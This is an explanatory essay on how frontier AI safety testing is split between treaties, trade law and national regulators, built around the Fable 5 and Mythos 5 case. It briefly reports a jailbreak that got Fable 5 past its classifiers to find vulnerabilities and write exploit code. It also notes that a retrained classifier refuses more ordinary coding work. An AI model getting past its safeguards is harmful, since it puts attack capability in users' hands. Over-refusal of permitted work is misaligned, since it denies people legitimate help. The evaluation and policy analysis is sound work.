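# Dividing the safety evaluation of AI systems between international agreements and national authorities

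## The tasks to be divided and the two points at which a state can stop a model

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and people in nearly every country use them. Governments want to know whether a new model is dangerous, so they have to decide who tests it, whether a test in one country counts in another, and which authority may keep the model off sale. International agreements could settle some of these questions. National authorities decide the rest, partly because they have the legal powers and partly because few governments will let others judge a model that can break into computers.

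The models at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The term gained official standing in November 2023, at an AI safety summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park. There 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration about models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. Under this definition, a model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear, even if it has not changed, so any rule that relies on the term will cover different models over time. In 2024 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, still found no consensus on how a "frontier" model differs from an "advanced" or a "general purpose" one. EU law instead refers to general-purpose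 AI models "with systemic risk".

### What a safety evaluation consists of

Researchers typically evaluate a model by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. Some tests measure what the model can do, while others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. Testers also attack the safeguards that developers add to keep the public from using a model's dangerous abilities.

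Claude Fable 5 is a useful example because its developer, the American company Anthropic, released the same model in two forms. Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, is the public version, with safeguards that block risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) but lacks those safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few vetted partners who defend important software.

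One dangerous-capability test measures how well a model can write exploits, code that uses a flaw in a program to break in. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher on such tests than Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, and modestly higher than Mythos Preview, its restricted predecessor. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but scored about the same as Opus 4.8, because its safeguards detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to Opus 4.8 to answer. The results therefore depended on which version the tester had. Public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also run these tests. The institute examined Mythos Preview in April 2026 and found a significant leap over earlier models. However, The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that the institute could not say with certainty whether the model could break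 into well-defended systems.

A safeguard test assumes that a model has a dangerous ability and tries to get past the measures that block its use. Fable 5's safeguards consist largely of classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch an exchange and block harmful requests or answers. Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past them. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the safeguards before and after the change. The 99% figure covers only that technique, and any other would need its own test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible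 to make any model fully resistant to such "jailbreaks".

### Where the idea of sharing the work came from

Governments first tried to divide this testing on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit. Leaders from ten countries and the European Union met representatives of ten AI companies and business units, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral AI. China, which had signed the declaration the day before, was not listed as a participant. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, records that governments recognised their growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their own countries, before and after deployment. They added that this did not reduce the responsibility of governments elsewhere to protect their citizens from models deployed there. They planned to share results with the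 countries where a model would be deployed, when they could do so safely.

This arrangement already divides the work. The developer's home state ensures the tests are done and shares the results with the users' state, which keeps its powers. But the participants made no binding commitments, and they agreed on no procedure for cases where two governments interpret the same result differently.

Britain used the occasion to launch its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Six months later, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which declared a "shared ambition" to build an international network of such bodies. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco that November. Kenya joined as a founding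 member; Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, were not listed separately from the European Commission. By December 2025 the members had renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, and the AI Security Institute now describes its work as strengthening the science behind evaluation. The Seoul signatories gave the network no right to access models and no say over their release.

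### Five tasks inside "oversight"

Talk of "overseeing" frontier models runs together five pieces of work:

1. Setting the standard: someone decides which dangers matter and how much of each is too much.
2. Obtaining access: someone gets the model, with or without its safeguards, for long enough to examine it.
3. Running the tests.
4. Judging the results: someone decides whether the scores mean that the model has crossed the line.
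5. Acting: someone releases the model, restricts it or withdraws it.

These tasks can be split between different offices and levels of government. An international body can write a standard without any power over a company. Access depends on who has influence over the developer, which may be its home government, a government whose market it wants to sell in, or an outside tester it has chosen to trust. Running tests takes skilled people and computing power, and a public authority can hire both. Only states and the EU currently have the legal power to act against a company's wishes.

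The tasks depend on one another, and most of all on access to the model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with a model called Astra before its release, but got four and cut the scope of its work. NPR notes that, under a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Anyone who later uses SecureBio's evidence to judge Astra's biological risk is limited by the short testing period, whatever standard they apply.

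Testing and judging are easier to confuse, since the same people often do both. The British government separated them at the outset. According to Pinsent Masons, it said in 2023 that its institute would not label any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. The institute would report its findings, and companies and ministers would decide what to do about them. This separation helps countries cooperate, because a government can accept a foreign laboratory's measurements while still deciding for itself how much risk to accept.

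### The exit gate and the entry gate

When a state does act, it can stop a model at two points. The state where the developer is based can stop it from leaving (the exit gate), and the state where the users are can stop it from entering (the entry gate).

The United States can stop a model from leaving the country through export control law, under which a firm may need a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. This law fits frontier models badly. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the weights of the leading American models stay on servers in the United States while customers all over the world use them through the cloud, so nothing obviously crosses a border. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export would be the weights,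 the act of computing an answer, or the capability itself.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, governs entry to the European market. A company can offer a general-purpose model in Europe without first getting a licence from the EU, but it is accountable for the model afterwards. Under *Article 93* of the Act, the European Commission may request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. In urgent cases, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to keep a model off the market as an interim measure, based on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act and that there is a risk of serious damage.

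Blocking a model's exit affects more countries than blocking its entry. If the developer's home state blocks exit, every other country loses the model without having a vote in the decision. An importing state that blocks entry takes the model away only from its own residents, and a criminal abroad can still use it to attack their computers. An entry ban is therefore a better remedy for harm that comes from using the product, such as manipulation of the user, than for attacks from outside. Both measures depend on a company running the model on machines it controls, so that it can switch the model off. Once a developer has published the weights for anyone to download, neither state can recall the copies.

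### One model through both gates

Fable 5 shows how the five tasks are divided in practice. On the American side, Anthropic did most of them itself. It set the standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which distinguishes help with making known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) from help with making new ones (CB-2). It gave outsiders access voluntarily. It ran the tests, with contributions from the UK institute and from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. It then judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it conceded in the system card that this was a much less clear call than for earlier models. An assessor with less at stake might have reached the opposite conclusion. After clearing the model itself, Anthropic released it.

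Three days later the US government took over the last two tasks. The Commerce Department, which had learned of Amazon's jailbreak, required a licence before any foreign national could use either version. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, describes treating a model as a controlled item and treating access to it as an export as both novel. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans in real time, so it shut the model off for everybody, including Americans. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

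The dispute in between was over how to judge the finding, which both sides had. Anthropic reran the Amazon tasks on other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. It concluded that the jailbreak had exposed nothing special. Officials had thought the jailbreak serious enough to halt a product worldwide. Anthropic observes that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak should make them act. This is a fair description of what went wrong, though it comes from the company that lost three weeks of sales. The government's reasoning is harder to assess because its letter was not public when Hoefer wrote, and the accounts of its motives were mostly second-hand. A European regulator deciding whether to follow the American judgement would have had little information to use.

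The same model met a different standard on entering the European market. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must deal with several kinds of large-scale harm. These include cyberattacks, disasters involving nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical material, models that escape human control, the manipulation of people, and damage to their fundamental rights. The Commission can enforce these duties against Anthropic's Irish subsidiary, which is the official provider of the company's models in the European Economic Area. The duties had applied since 2025, but in June the Commission could not yet enforce them. It gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only on 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as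 Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The American government was therefore the only one that could force Fable 5 off the market in its first eight weeks.

Since August the Commission can also take up the other tasks. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, its AI Office may evaluate a model, demand access to it and appoint independent experts to run the tests. Under the July regulation, that access can extend to the weights and to everything the provider's own employees can reach. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so a demand for the weights of the product on sale would presumably also cover the abilities beneath its safeguards. The AI Office began with formal requests for information, sending the first to model providers on 29 August. Some of them concerned security and external evaluation. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes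 a full evaluation as the next step if the answers are inadequate.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that Europe first got access to Mythos 5 in September, when ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received it after months of negotiation with Anthropic. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. By September, Europeans had been able to buy Fable 5 for more than two months. A model can therefore be on sale in a country that is unable to examine it without its safeguards.

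### Market access, safety and security

Trade, safety and security officials all have an interest in such a model, for different reasons. Trade officials are concerned with market access, which is permission, under law or treaty, to sell or offer something in a country. They want to know whether the product meets local rules and whether foreign sellers get the same treatment as domestic ones. Safety oversight deals with harm to users or bystanders, whether or not anyone intended it. Security oversight deals with which adversaries might get hold of the model and what they would do with it. For most goods, these concerns are separate, and ministries can easily distinguish them. A toaster that can electrocute its owner is a safety problem, while a missile component that can reach the wrong army is a security problem.

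A model that finds software flaws belongs to all three. Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the user means to repair it or exploit it, so a state that blocks the model, or cannot get it, also leaves its own defenders without it. Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, called it an urgent question whether models this powerful would reach the open market at all, and The Decoder reports that she saw national and European security at stake.

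Governments classify the same ability differently. The EU includes "cyber offence" in a product law, alongside manipulation and fundamental rights. The US Commerce Department justified its June order partly by the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the model, according to Mondaq. CAISI, which tested the safeguards, is part of the same department.

The remedy also fell under all three headings. The classifier that Anthropic trained during the restriction blocks more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging than the old one did. A programmer in Lyon who came back to Fable 5 on 1 July found that it refused more of her ordinary work because of a security dispute in Washington. Whether a government calls such a change a product requirement, a safety measure or a security measure matters a good deal under trade treaties, since states have bound themselves far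 more tightly on product requirements than on security measures.

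## What trade and other treaties settle, and what they leave to each state

No treaty specifically addresses whether one country may test another's frontier model before it goes on sale. The rules that apply come from trade agreements, most of them older than the models, and from a few recent texts on digital trade and AI. To see how these rules apply, suppose Canada bans the sale of any frontier model until a Canadian government laboratory has tested it. The laboratory takes 30 days, tests each model with its safeguards switched off, and ignores tests done abroad. The law also applies to Canadian developers, but nearly all the models it covers are American or Chinese.

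### Whether a model is a good or a service

The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members include Canada, the United States, China and the EU, has separate rules for goods and services. Its *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (the TBT Agreement) applies to "all products", and an annex excludes services. Its *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS) applies to services, including those supplied from one country to a customer in another.

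A programmer in Toronto who pays to use Fable 5 on Anthropic's American servers is almost certainly buying a service. A factory that imports a robot with a model installed on it is buying a good. Downloaded weights are harder to classify. WTO members have disagreed since the 1990s over whether software delivered over a network rather than on a disc is a good or a service.

The TBT Agreement, which covers goods, has detailed rules on testing and on accepting other countries' tests. GATS, which covers services, has few such rules, and most of them bind a country only in sectors it has chosen to open. Since most customers reach the leading models over a network, GATS's weaker rules probably govern most of the trade in them.

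### The rules for goods

For the imported robot, the TBT Agreement would treat Canada's law as two kinds of measure. A limit on the model's capabilities is a technical regulation, a mandatory rule about a product's characteristics. The laboratory's test is a conformity assessment procedure, which is any procedure for showing that a product meets a requirement. For both kinds, Canada must treat imports no worse than domestic products, so a law that applied only to foreign models would breach the agreement.

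Article 2.2 forbids technical regulations that restrict trade more than a legitimate objective requires. Such objectives include human safety and national security, so Canada's aims would qualify, but a WTO panel (the experts who hear a trade dispute) would examine Canada's methods more closely. The United States could argue that a narrower law would protect Canadians just as well, and the panel would have to weigh that argument against the harm a dangerous model could do.

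Where a relevant international standard exists or is nearly finished, Article 2.4 requires members to base their regulations on it, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. Article 5.4 has a similar rule for test methods. If a country's safety regulation follows the standard, panels presume under Article 2.5 that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although another member can try to prove otherwise.

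Canada would currently find few international standards to follow, because governments have not even agreed on when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. The testing bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science could write a common method, but it might not count as an international standard. The TBT Agreement defines an international body as one open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, and the network is a small group of governments. Unless the network opened its membership to all those bodies, or passed its method to an organization that does, Canada could ignore the method without breaching Article 2.4.

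The most vulnerable part of the Canadian law is its ban on considering foreign tests. Article 6.1 requires members to accept the results of other members' procedures "whenever possible", even when those procedures differ from their own. This duty applies only if the importing country is satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. Canada could therefore examine an American test of Fable 5 and reject it because the testers had too little time, never saw the model without its safeguards, or lacked the competence that members may consider under the article. Rejecting every foreign result without examining it is much harder to defend.

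Two other provisions have a similar aim but are weaker. Article 2.7 requires members to give "positive consideration" to treating another country's different regulations as equivalent to their own, again provided they are satisfied that those regulations meet the objectives of their own. Article 6.3 encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements, in which each side accepts the other's test results or certificates. Neither provision obliges Canada to reach an agreement.

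The TBT Agreement also limits how Canada may run the laboratory. Canada may not test more strictly than it needs to for adequate confidence, it may request only the information it needs, and it must protect commercial secrets as carefully for foreign firms as for Canadian ones. When a product changes after approval, Article 5.2.7 limits the new assessment to what is necessary to check that the product still complies. This could matter a good deal for AI, because developers change their models often. When Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 in June, the weights stayed the same. Canada could have tested the classifier, but it would have struggled to justify spending another 30 days testing everything else.

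Canada would normally have to publish its plans, notify the other members through the WTO and leave time for comments. It could skip these steps if an urgent safety or national security problem arose, provided it notified the others immediately afterwards and heard their objections. Under the agreement, a government can therefore act on a sudden discovery about a model, but must explain its action soon after.

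### The rules for services

If the Toronto programmer uses the model over the internet, GATS replaces most of these duties with weaker ones. One strong rule, Article II, applies whatever a country has promised. It requires each member to treat the services and suppliers of every other member no worse than like ones from anywhere else. Canada could not test Chinese models but not American ones of the same kind unless an exception allowed it.

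The other main rules depend on each country's schedule, which lists the sectors it has agreed to open and the conditions it has attached. Governments wrote most of these schedules in the 1990s, when the nearest category to a chatbot was computer services. If Canada's commitments on computer services cover frontier models, it must give foreign suppliers national treatment, which means treating them no worse than its own. Identical rules can still breach this duty if they give domestic firms a competitive advantage. American developers would point out that a law aimed at frontier models applies almost entirely to foreign firms. Canada would answer that it based the threshold on danger, and that the law covers foreign models because foreign firms build the most capable ones.

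Whether the law also breaches Canada's market access commitments depends on how a panel classifies it. Article XVI lists forbidden restrictions, such as quotas on the number of suppliers or the volume of services. In *US – Gambling*, a dispute over an American ban on online betting, the WTO's judges treated a complete ban as a quota of zero. By the same logic, a model that failed Canada's safety test would face a forbidden quota, even though the test does not look like one, and Canada would need an exception to keep the model out. Joost Pauwelyn, a trade lawyer, considers the boundary between market access and ordinary regulation unsettled. He warns that the *Gambling* approach could take the WTO much further into domestic regulation than its members agreed to. His objection seems especially strong for safety tests, which are useful only if some models can fail them.

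If the law counts as ordinary regulation, Article VI applies. It required members to develop general rules on licensing and technical standards, and paragraph 5 provides a limited check in the meantime. A complaining country has to show that the Canadian requirement undermines a specific commitment, that nobody could reasonably have expected the requirement when Canada made that commitment, and that it fails at least one of several criteria. These include that requirements be objective and transparent and no more burdensome than necessary "to ensure the quality of the service". It would be easy to show that the requirement was unexpected, because hardly any trade negotiator in 1994 was thinking about bioweapons evaluations. The quality criterion is an awkward fit because Canada is testing for harm to third parties, which a high-quality service may still cause, for example by writing effective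 malware.

GATS leaves Canada almost completely free to decide whether to accept foreign tests. Under Article VII, a member "may" recognise licences, certificates or requirements met in another country, by agreement or on its own initiative, but has no duty to do so. If Canada recognised British certificates, however, it would have to give other interested members a fair chance to negotiate similar terms or to show that their own certificates deserved the same treatment. The article refers to the certification of "services suppliers", so a certificate for Anthropic as a company would fit the wording, but a test of one model might not.

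If Canada lost on any of these points, it could still invoke the general exceptions in Article XIV. According to the WTO text, they cover measures necessary to protect human life or health, and measures to maintain public order when a threat to a fundamental interest of society is "genuine and sufficiently serious". The risk that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen easily fits this wording. Canada would have to show that the test was necessary and that it did not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where like conditions prevail. If the test is really meant for safety, these exceptions are probably a better defence than national security.

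All these rules concern what a state lets into its market. GATS does much less to limit a state's control over exports, because its main duties protect foreign services and their suppliers, not foreign customers. When the US government cut foreigners off from Fable 5 in June, the Canadians who lost the service had no obvious claim under the treaty, since the supplier was American. The WTO's main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), does restrict export bans, so the same order applied to a shipment of robots would have needed a legal justification.

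### Source-code clauses

Newer trade agreements include a rule that could limit what testers may demand. Software companies worried that governments would make them hand over source code, the text that programmers write, before letting them enter a market. Article 19.16 of the Government of Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, which Americans call the USMCA, forbids each party to require access to source code, or to "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition for importing, selling or using the software.

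An exception lets a regulator or court obtain the code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, argues in its *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) that this helps only after documented harm, and that regulators may be unable to justify an investigation without seeing the code. The wording is somewhat broader than that, because an "inspection" or "examination" need not follow an injury. Canada could therefore probably examine the code of one model that gave it cause for concern. The word "specific" makes it hard to use the exception for a law requiring every developer to hand over code before every sale. It is also doubtful whether Canada could pass the code to a private testing company, because the exception provides for access by the regulator.

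Most safety evaluations would not fall under the clause, because testers can question a model through the same connection that a customer uses. To test without safeguards, they need the developer to switch off the classifiers, but they do not need to read any code, so Canada's 30-day test could go ahead as planned.

It is less clear how the agreement treats demands for the weights, which are produced by training and not written as source code. A developer could argue that the USMCA defines an algorithm broadly, as a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem, and that weights and code together make up such a sequence. The phrase "expressed in that source code" weakens this argument, because what the model has learned is in the weights. The three governments could settle the matter in their current review of the agreement. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker*, published by the ICPA, a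 trade association, lists a side letter on source code and model weights as a possible change, though the ICPA had found no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal on digital trade in published government text.

The laboratory might also insist on running the weights on its own machines in Ottawa. Article 19.12 forbids a government from requiring a company to use or locate computing facilities in its territory as a condition of doing business there. Canada would argue that it was borrowing a copy for a month and that the company could run its service from anywhere. A panel might well agree, but the clause gives a developer some bargaining power. The trade agreement between the EU and the UK has a similar clause.

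Article 207 of the same EU–UK agreement forbids either side to require access to source code, whether or not the demand is a condition of sale. The exceptions include orders by courts and competition authorities, and requirements by regulators under laws that protect "public safety with regard to users online". A British regulator could rely on the latter exception if a French model manipulated its users. If the risk were that criminals would use the model to attack a hospital, the people in danger would not be its users, and Britain might have to rely on the agreement's general or security exceptions instead.

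The EU left regulators more freedom in its *Agreement on digital trade* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) with Singapore, which according to the European Commission has been in force since 1 February 2026. Article 11 begins with the usual ban, which covers source code but does not mention algorithms. It then preserves the right of regulators and conformity assessment bodies to require source code "either prior to or following" sale, to secure compliance with laws that pursue legitimate public policy objectives. If Singapore passed Canada's law and applied it to a model from the French developer Mistral AI, Singapore's laboratory could ask for the code before the first sale and explain which legal requirement it was checking.

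| | USMCA, Article 19.16 | EU–Singapore, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | Source code |
| Who may still demand access | Regulators and judicial authorities | The same, plus law enforcement and conformity assessment bodies |
| When | For a specific investigation, inspection, examination or case | Before or after sale, to check compliance with the law |
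| Weights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Two other articles of the Singapore agreement are relevant to testing. Article 8 forbids prior authorisation "solely on the ground that a service is provided online". It should still allow a licence that depends on a model's dangerous abilities, since that is a different ground. Article 23 borrows the TBT Agreement's definitions and commits both sides to try to use arrangements for recognising each other's test results and, in new areas of mutual interest, to try to do the same for services relevant to digital trade. This narrows the gap between goods and services, although a promise to "endeavour" gives a reluctant government wide discretion.

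### The security exceptions

A state that cannot comply with these rules may claim that its security requires the breach. The Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025), a teaching casebook, reprints the clause for goods, Article XXI of GATT. The article lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms or other supplies for a military establishment, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Article XIV bis of GATS is nearly the same, but it covers services that provision a military establishment where GATT covers arms and supplies.

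The words "which it considers" led some governments to argue that only the state concerned can judge whether the exception applies. No WTO panel ruled on this until Ukraine complained about Russian restrictions on freight. Russia had forced lorries and trains from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to detour through Belarus, and had banned some goods from transit altogether. The panel's report, the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), divided the decision between the state and the panel:

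| Question | Who decides | How |
|---|---|---|
| Did one of the listed circumstances exist? | The panel | As an objective fact |
| What are the state's essential security interests? | The state | In good faith, and with enough explanation to show that they are real |
| Could the measure protect those interests? | The panel | It need only be plausible |
| Was the measure necessary? | The state | The panel does not review this |

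The WTO panel described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability "engulfing or surrounding a state". Political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they also raise military interests or interests in law and public order. The further an emergency is from armed conflict, the more detail a state must give in explaining itself. Russia said very little, but the panel noted that the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict in Ukraine. The panel accepted Russia's account as "minimally satisfactory" and ruled in its favour.

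### Whether security can justify almost any restriction on AI

Russia's victory could be read to mean that a government can justify almost any restriction on AI this way. A model that can find flaws in military networks has an obvious connection to defence, the plausibility test is easy to pass, and nobody reviews whether a milder measure would have worked. The article *Separating the Political from the Economic* finds obvious economic motives behind Russia's transit restrictions and questions whether the measures were plausible or in good faith. If those restrictions passed, an AI ban that also helped a domestic developer could pass too.

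However, the state first has to show that one of the listed circumstances exists, and Canada's law would probably fail this test. Canada has trade quarrels with the United States, but these don't qualify under the panel's reasoning. It would have a better case against a Chinese model if it cited specific hostile acts and explained what it feared. Ukraine could easily justify blocking a Russian model. But the Canadian law is permanent and applies to models from every country, including allies, whereas the exception covers action during an emergency. Canada might argue that a worldwide wave of AI-assisted attacks was itself an emergency, since the panel did count interests in law and public order. It would have to describe the danger in detail, and the circumstances would still differ greatly from those in the case Russia won.

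The arms and supplies part of the exception also has limits. A government could use it to stop a developer from serving a foreign army. The US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 out of concern about foreign military intelligence, but its order covered every foreign national. In the Russian case, the panel noted that "relating to" requires a close and genuine relationship between ends and means. Barring foreign civilians, such as a programmer in Lyon, is a rather indirect way to keep a model from a hostile army.

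The claim is wrong as a reading of WTO law, but in practice it is closer to the truth for a powerful country. The United States holds that Article XXI is not open to review, and a 2019 comment, *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, said the country was unlikely to comply with a ruling against its steel tariffs. In December 2022 panels rejected its security defence of those tariffs. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no judges to hear the case, and the rulings never took effect. Unlike Article XXI, the USMCA's security exception, Article 32.2, does not list the circumstances in which it applies. A party may apply whatever measures it considers necessary for its essential security, so the claim is nearly correct between Canada and the United States.

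Under Article XIV bis of GATS, as in GATT, a member may also withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. This part of the exception may matter more for cooperation on testing, and it applies even without a war or an emergency. If a government finds that a model can hack into power stations, it can refuse to tell its trading partners how it knows, even while it blocks the model.

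### Treaties that set national security aside

Trade agreements treat security as an exception to rules that otherwise apply, while some newer law on AI excludes it from its scope. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3(2), parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Matters of national defence fall outside the convention altogether.

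For civilian uses, the convention would support Canada's law more than restrict it. Under Article 16, parties are expected to require testing of AI systems before first use "where appropriate". Each state decides when testing is appropriate, and the convention gives no state a right to another's test results.

The convention is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU had ratified, on 15 May. According to the Council of Europe, the convention takes effect after a three-month wait once it has five ratifications, including at least three from Council member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from states that are. With the three-month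 wait, the convention cannot take effect before 2027.

The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) suggests reasons for the delay. Parliaments and ministries have to approve the text, and some governments may be wary of the conference of parties that would interpret it and monitor compliance. Signing brings a country credit and requires little of it. Signatories do have a small legal duty not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose before they ratify, but Canada's test would hardly do that.

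The EU makes a similar division inside its own borders, but its law on the market side is much stronger. The AI Act harmonises the rules for selling AI across the member states. According to its opening recital, this prevents them from adding their own restrictions unless the Act allows it, so France could not copy Canada's law for the French market. The recital refers to "AI-based goods and services", so the EU has avoided the classification problem that the WTO faces. The Commission decides whether a frontier model may stay on the market.

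Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state, and Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves their powers in this field untouched. The Act also does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Fable 5 stays within the Act even if the German army buys a subscription, because it is not sold or used exclusively for those purposes. A version built only for that army would fall outside the Act, and Germany could test it as it chose.

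The hardest case is a model on public sale that one member state considers a threat to its security. The government could easily bar its own intelligence agencies from using the model. If it tried to ban sales to everyone, the Commission or the developer could argue that the ban was really market regulation. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by citing national security. Unlike a WTO panel, the court has judges in place, and member states generally obey it.

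## The national bodies that test models and the powers they have

Trade law leaves states fairly free to test frontier models, but they still need skilled testers and access to the models. Around a dozen governments have set up testing bodies since 2023, but most of these bodies cannot require developers to hand anything over. The EU's AI Office can, and China's internet regulator can block a chatbot's public release until its developer files test results. The American and British bodies have much more experience testing models for dangerous abilities, but they depend on voluntary agreements with companies.

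### The United States: CAISI and its agreements

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

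The agreements let CAISI examine models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can measure the model's own capabilities. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. The purposes NIST lists are sharing information, prompting voluntary product improvements, and helping the government understand AI capabilities and international competition, and they do not include stopping a release.

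A company can also decline to have its models tested. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that in late June the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models, although OpenAI, Google and others were already doing so.

In the autumn the administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because it had decided to call all AI "super intelligence". It also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (2026), the journalist David Sanger calls the centre a bit player beside its British counterpart. That seems unfair to its testing, given how many evaluations it has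 done, but about right for its influence over decisions. When the president created a formal review of frontier models in June, he gave the main decision to an intelligence agency.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build a review with the following steps:

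1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

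The 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, who receive it before the public. Officials may therefore have a model for longer than a month before ordinary customers do, or for much less, because 30 days is a maximum and the order sets no minimum. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the period was cut from 90 days in an earlier draft, but loosely describes it as a month of access before publication.

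The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen. CAISI would have to identify such a model under its own agreements.

The order also says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5. This did not conflict with the order, because the department relied on export control law and the disclaimer limits only the order's own section. But it showed that developers could not treat the order as a promise that the government would not block a model. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) more accurately describes the order, in its full title, as a voluntary framework with mandatory implications.

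Officials finished the framework by early August but did not publish it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" something to everyone. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting accepted the arrangement, while the public and much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. A small developer could hardly tell whether its next model would qualify. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocacy groups asked the president to release the text. It was still unpublished a day later,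 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
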